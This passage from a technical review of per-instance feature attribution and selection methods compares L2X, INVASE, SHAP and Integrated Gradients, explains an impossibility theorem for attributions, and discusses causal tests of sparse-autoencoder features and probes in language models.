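The method was tested on three two-class tasks, using post-hoc accuracy and a measure called "causal effect". The causal effect is the probability of the class given the selected patches minus its probability given the same number of random patches.

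| Task | Shown | Post-hoc accuracy: new method, L2X | Causal effect: new method, L2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 4 of 49 patches | 95.3%, 94.2% | 0.351, 0.318 |
| T-shirts and shoes | 4 of 49 patches | 91.0%, 88.5% | 0.177, 0.138 |
| Birds and trucks | 20% of pixels | 60.0%, 51.0% | 0.078, −0.017 |

The gains are mostly small, and with six patches L2X was slightly ahead on clothing. On birds and trucks, where guessing would get 50%, L2X's accuracy had a standard deviation of 13 points across five runs. Both measures also test whether the selected patches are enough, although the method looks for patches that the classifier needs. Blanking the selected patches and measuring how the output changes would have been a more direct test.

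*Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers* (Tan, 2025) uses the same objective but estimates it from the similarities between cases in a training batch. Across 14 two-class tasks built from the same three image collections, the method had the highest post-hoc accuracy at every subset size, 0.2 to 3.5 percentage points above INVASE. Tan concludes that the method is also superior in causal effect, but the experiments measured only post-hoc accuracy.

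Both papers need an assumption to turn conditional mutual information into a causal measure. Panda and colleagues assume that pixels depend only on other pixels in the same patch, and Tan's causal diagram treats the selected and unselected patches as independent. Real images violate this assumption of independence between patches whenever an edge or a colour continues from one patch into the next. Tan distrusts mutual information because an input can score highly through its correlation with influential inputs, which is the situation the assumption excludes.

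Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical inputs, such as two readings of one quantity. Tan starts from a measure of influence that fixes x₂ by intervention. This leaves x₁ free to vary, so x₁ gets 1 bit for Model A. Conditional mutual information involves no intervention and wrongly gives x₁ 0 bits.

Panda and colleagues' software is more causal than their formula because blanking a patch is an intervention. It would detect Model A's use of x₁ when both inputs are 1. But the training loss no longer measures uncertainty. With two classes, uncertainty peaks when the classifier gives them equal probability, whereas the loss keeps rewarding the selector as the classifier becomes confident in the wrong class. The selector may therefore learn to pick patches whose removal makes an 8 look like a 3.

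### What a correct score still omits

Suppose a method solves all these problems and reports exactly the right features. In the three-bit example, suppose also that the model gives the true probabilities and the case is a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. The best pair to show is a and c, which supports the same prediction as the full case and involves no encoding. A reader who sees "a = 1, c = 1" still lacks several things.

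Per-instance scores leave out the direction of a feature's effect. A model that outputs a and a model that outputs its opposite have the same mutual information with a. Pointwise scores have a sign, but it only shows whether this value favours the outcome compared with not knowing it. If both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous, readings of 190 and 60 can both score positively for high risk, although one patient needs a lower reading and the other a higher one. A negative score also doesn't mean that changing the feature would help. In this case, b has a negative Shapley value, but changing b has no effect while c = 1.

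The reader also can't tell which changes would alter the prediction. Switching c to 0 makes y follow b, which is 0, so the probability that y = 1 drops from 0.9 to 0.1. If b had been 1, the same switch would have changed nothing. The explanation "a = 1, c = 1" is equally good in both cases, because b affects the prediction only when c = 0.

Finally, a list of features doesn't include the rule that combines them. Suppose the inputs are two independent coin flips. Model D outputs 1 if either input is 1, and a second model outputs 0.5 + 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂. When both inputs are 1, both models output 1 and each input has an ordinary Shapley value of 0.125. But setting one input to 0 leaves Model D's output at 1 and lowers the second model's to 0.75.

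### The impossibility theorem

This kind of ambiguity is unavoidable for a large class of methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who has a score for one feature in one case and wants to infer how the model would respond to small changes in that feature. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the predicted chance of approval. The theorem applies to scores with two properties:

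- Complete: the scores of all the features sum to the model's output minus its average output over a set of baseline cases.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

For any such method, a rule may guess "rises" or "falls" from the scores. Its chance of being right on the rising model where it does worst and its chance on the falling model where it does worst add up to at most 1, a total that a coin flip also reaches.

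For a model with a single feature, completeness fixes the score at the output minus the average output. If an applicant's predicted chance is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, the score is 0.2. The score is the same whether the predicted chance rises or falls with income at the applicant's income, because the curve's shape elsewhere can always be adjusted to keep the average at 0.4. Linearity extends this to many features, since a model can depend on one feature and ignore the rest.

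The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously, that some baseline cases lie outside the range of changes in question, and that the model could be any function in a rich set. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition, but linear models don't, and most methods give the right answer for them.

The two definitions determine which methods the theorem covers:

| Method | Covered? | Reason |
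|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes on the way from a baseline to the case | yes | complete and linear |
| SHAP with independent draws | yes | complete and linear |
| SHAP with conditional draws, when features are correlated | no | can credit a feature the model ignores, so not linear |
| The gradient (the model's slope at the case), SmoothGrad (an average of nearby slopes), LIME | no | not complete |
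| Shapley values of pointwise mutual information | no | divide a log ratio of probabilities, not a difference from the average output |
| L2X, INVASE and other selectors | no | return a set of features, not scores with a fixed total |

A method that the theorem doesn't cover can still be unreliable. L2X, for example, can't distinguish Model A from Model B. The gradient, however, always shows whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes.

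Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether their result about the worst models matters in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used the scores to guess whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near random on images.

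Their remedy is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in the feature can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random tries detect such an effect at least 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

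### Pixels, words and internal features

Each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, which means nothing to a human reader on its own, just as the word "great" is misleading if the explanation leaves out "not". Neighbouring pixels are also nearly identical, so each adds almost no information to the rest, even when the region they form determines the prediction. Grouping pixels into patches addresses both problems but hides which part of the patch mattered.

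A patch also gives only a location, so the reader has to guess which property the classifier used there. Tan describes explanations that pick out a deer's antlers and a horse's solid-coloured belly. The classifier may use the antlers, but a patch over them also contains the trees behind them, and the selection would look the same if the classifier used the trees.

For language models, some researchers select the model's internal features instead, usually those of a sparse autoencoder. These features can correspond to whole topics, but they have no names. *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a mutual-information objective to pick ten words that describe each feature. Among features that were active in the test data, 67% of the descriptions counted as successful, compared with 59% for the usual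 method of listing the passages that activate a feature most. A language model both summarised the words and judged the result, so it remains unclear how well people would understand the descriptions.

Selecting internal features by mutual information has the same weakness as selecting inputs that way. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, studied models that ignore a passage when it contradicts what they learned in training. An earlier method ranks internal features by their mutual information with whether the answer follows the passage, and amplifies the top ones, often more than 50 in a single layer. When Zhang and colleagues amplified these features one at a time in Google's Gemma-2-9B, most had little effect. A few worked better alone than the whole group did, and in one layer the most useful feature ranked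 fairly low.

They attribute this to influential features switching on others, which then correlate with the answer but do little to produce it. They therefore measured which features activate which, and kept those that many others activate. In Gemma, this left eight features. Across three models and two datasets, accuracy was 18% higher on average than with the best method that amplifies large groups of features. The model had originally got every test case wrong, so the gain applies to correcting this particular fault.

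An experiment on a different kind of score supports the same conclusion. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. Only 12 of the 100 internal features the probe weighted most heavily were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Some of this gap is expected because the first group was selected partly for sensitivity.

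Tiwari and colleagues also checked that they hadn't broken the model. Every answer was still a valid "True" or "False", and removing the shared features reduced the size of the internal activity by only 5.7% on average. Checks like these make it less likely that the results come from a broken model, but they can't show that the altered activity would ever occur naturally.

A small effect from removal doesn't prove that a feature is unused either. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), removing an internal feature of GPT-2 that responds to a particular name made the model less likely to complete a sentence with that name. But when fifteen such features were removed together, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. Like Model D, it had other ways to reach the same answer.

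### Can people use the highlights?

The human tests of L2X and VIBI asked people to guess a model's output from the words each method selected. Success means that the words suggest that output to a reader, but not that the reader could predict the model's output for another review or notice when the model is wrong.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model's output and correct its mistakes, but they showed people the coefficients of a whole model instead of highlights for single cases. Seeing the coefficients of a small model helped people predict its output but made them worse at correcting its mistakes, and highlights could have a similar mixed effect. A fair test would give highlights to one group and withhold them from another, then ask both to predict the model's output after a highlighted feature has changed. The examples of Model D and the additive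 model suggest that highlights alone would often not be enough to make that prediction.

### What the scores are good for

Per-instance scores are easiest to justify when someone checks the result afterwards. Puli and colleagues mention studies that used feature attributions to find factors associated with debt defaults, discover a new class of antibiotics, and show that a model can detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from signals unrelated to the body.

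In drug discovery, the score only has to produce a better list of candidates than chance would, because laboratory tests determine which ones work. Identical features also do less harm here because, as with the leukaemia genes, it doesn't matter which copy a model uses.

In debugging, too, scores can suggest a problem that someone then checks directly. The shifted month in the bank's marketing data changed SAGE's score for that feature enough to point to the error, and an engineer could confirm it by looking at the dates. If the highlights on X-rays keep falling on a label in the corner, a researcher can cover the label and run the model again. The near-random results for SHAP and Integrated Gradients are a reason for caution about using them this way, although those tests changed one pixel at a time and a label covers many.

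These checks work only for features the method highlights. If a model relies on the label but the scanner type predicts its output equally well, a selector may highlight only the scanner type. Medically sensible highlights are therefore weak evidence that a model uses no shortcut.
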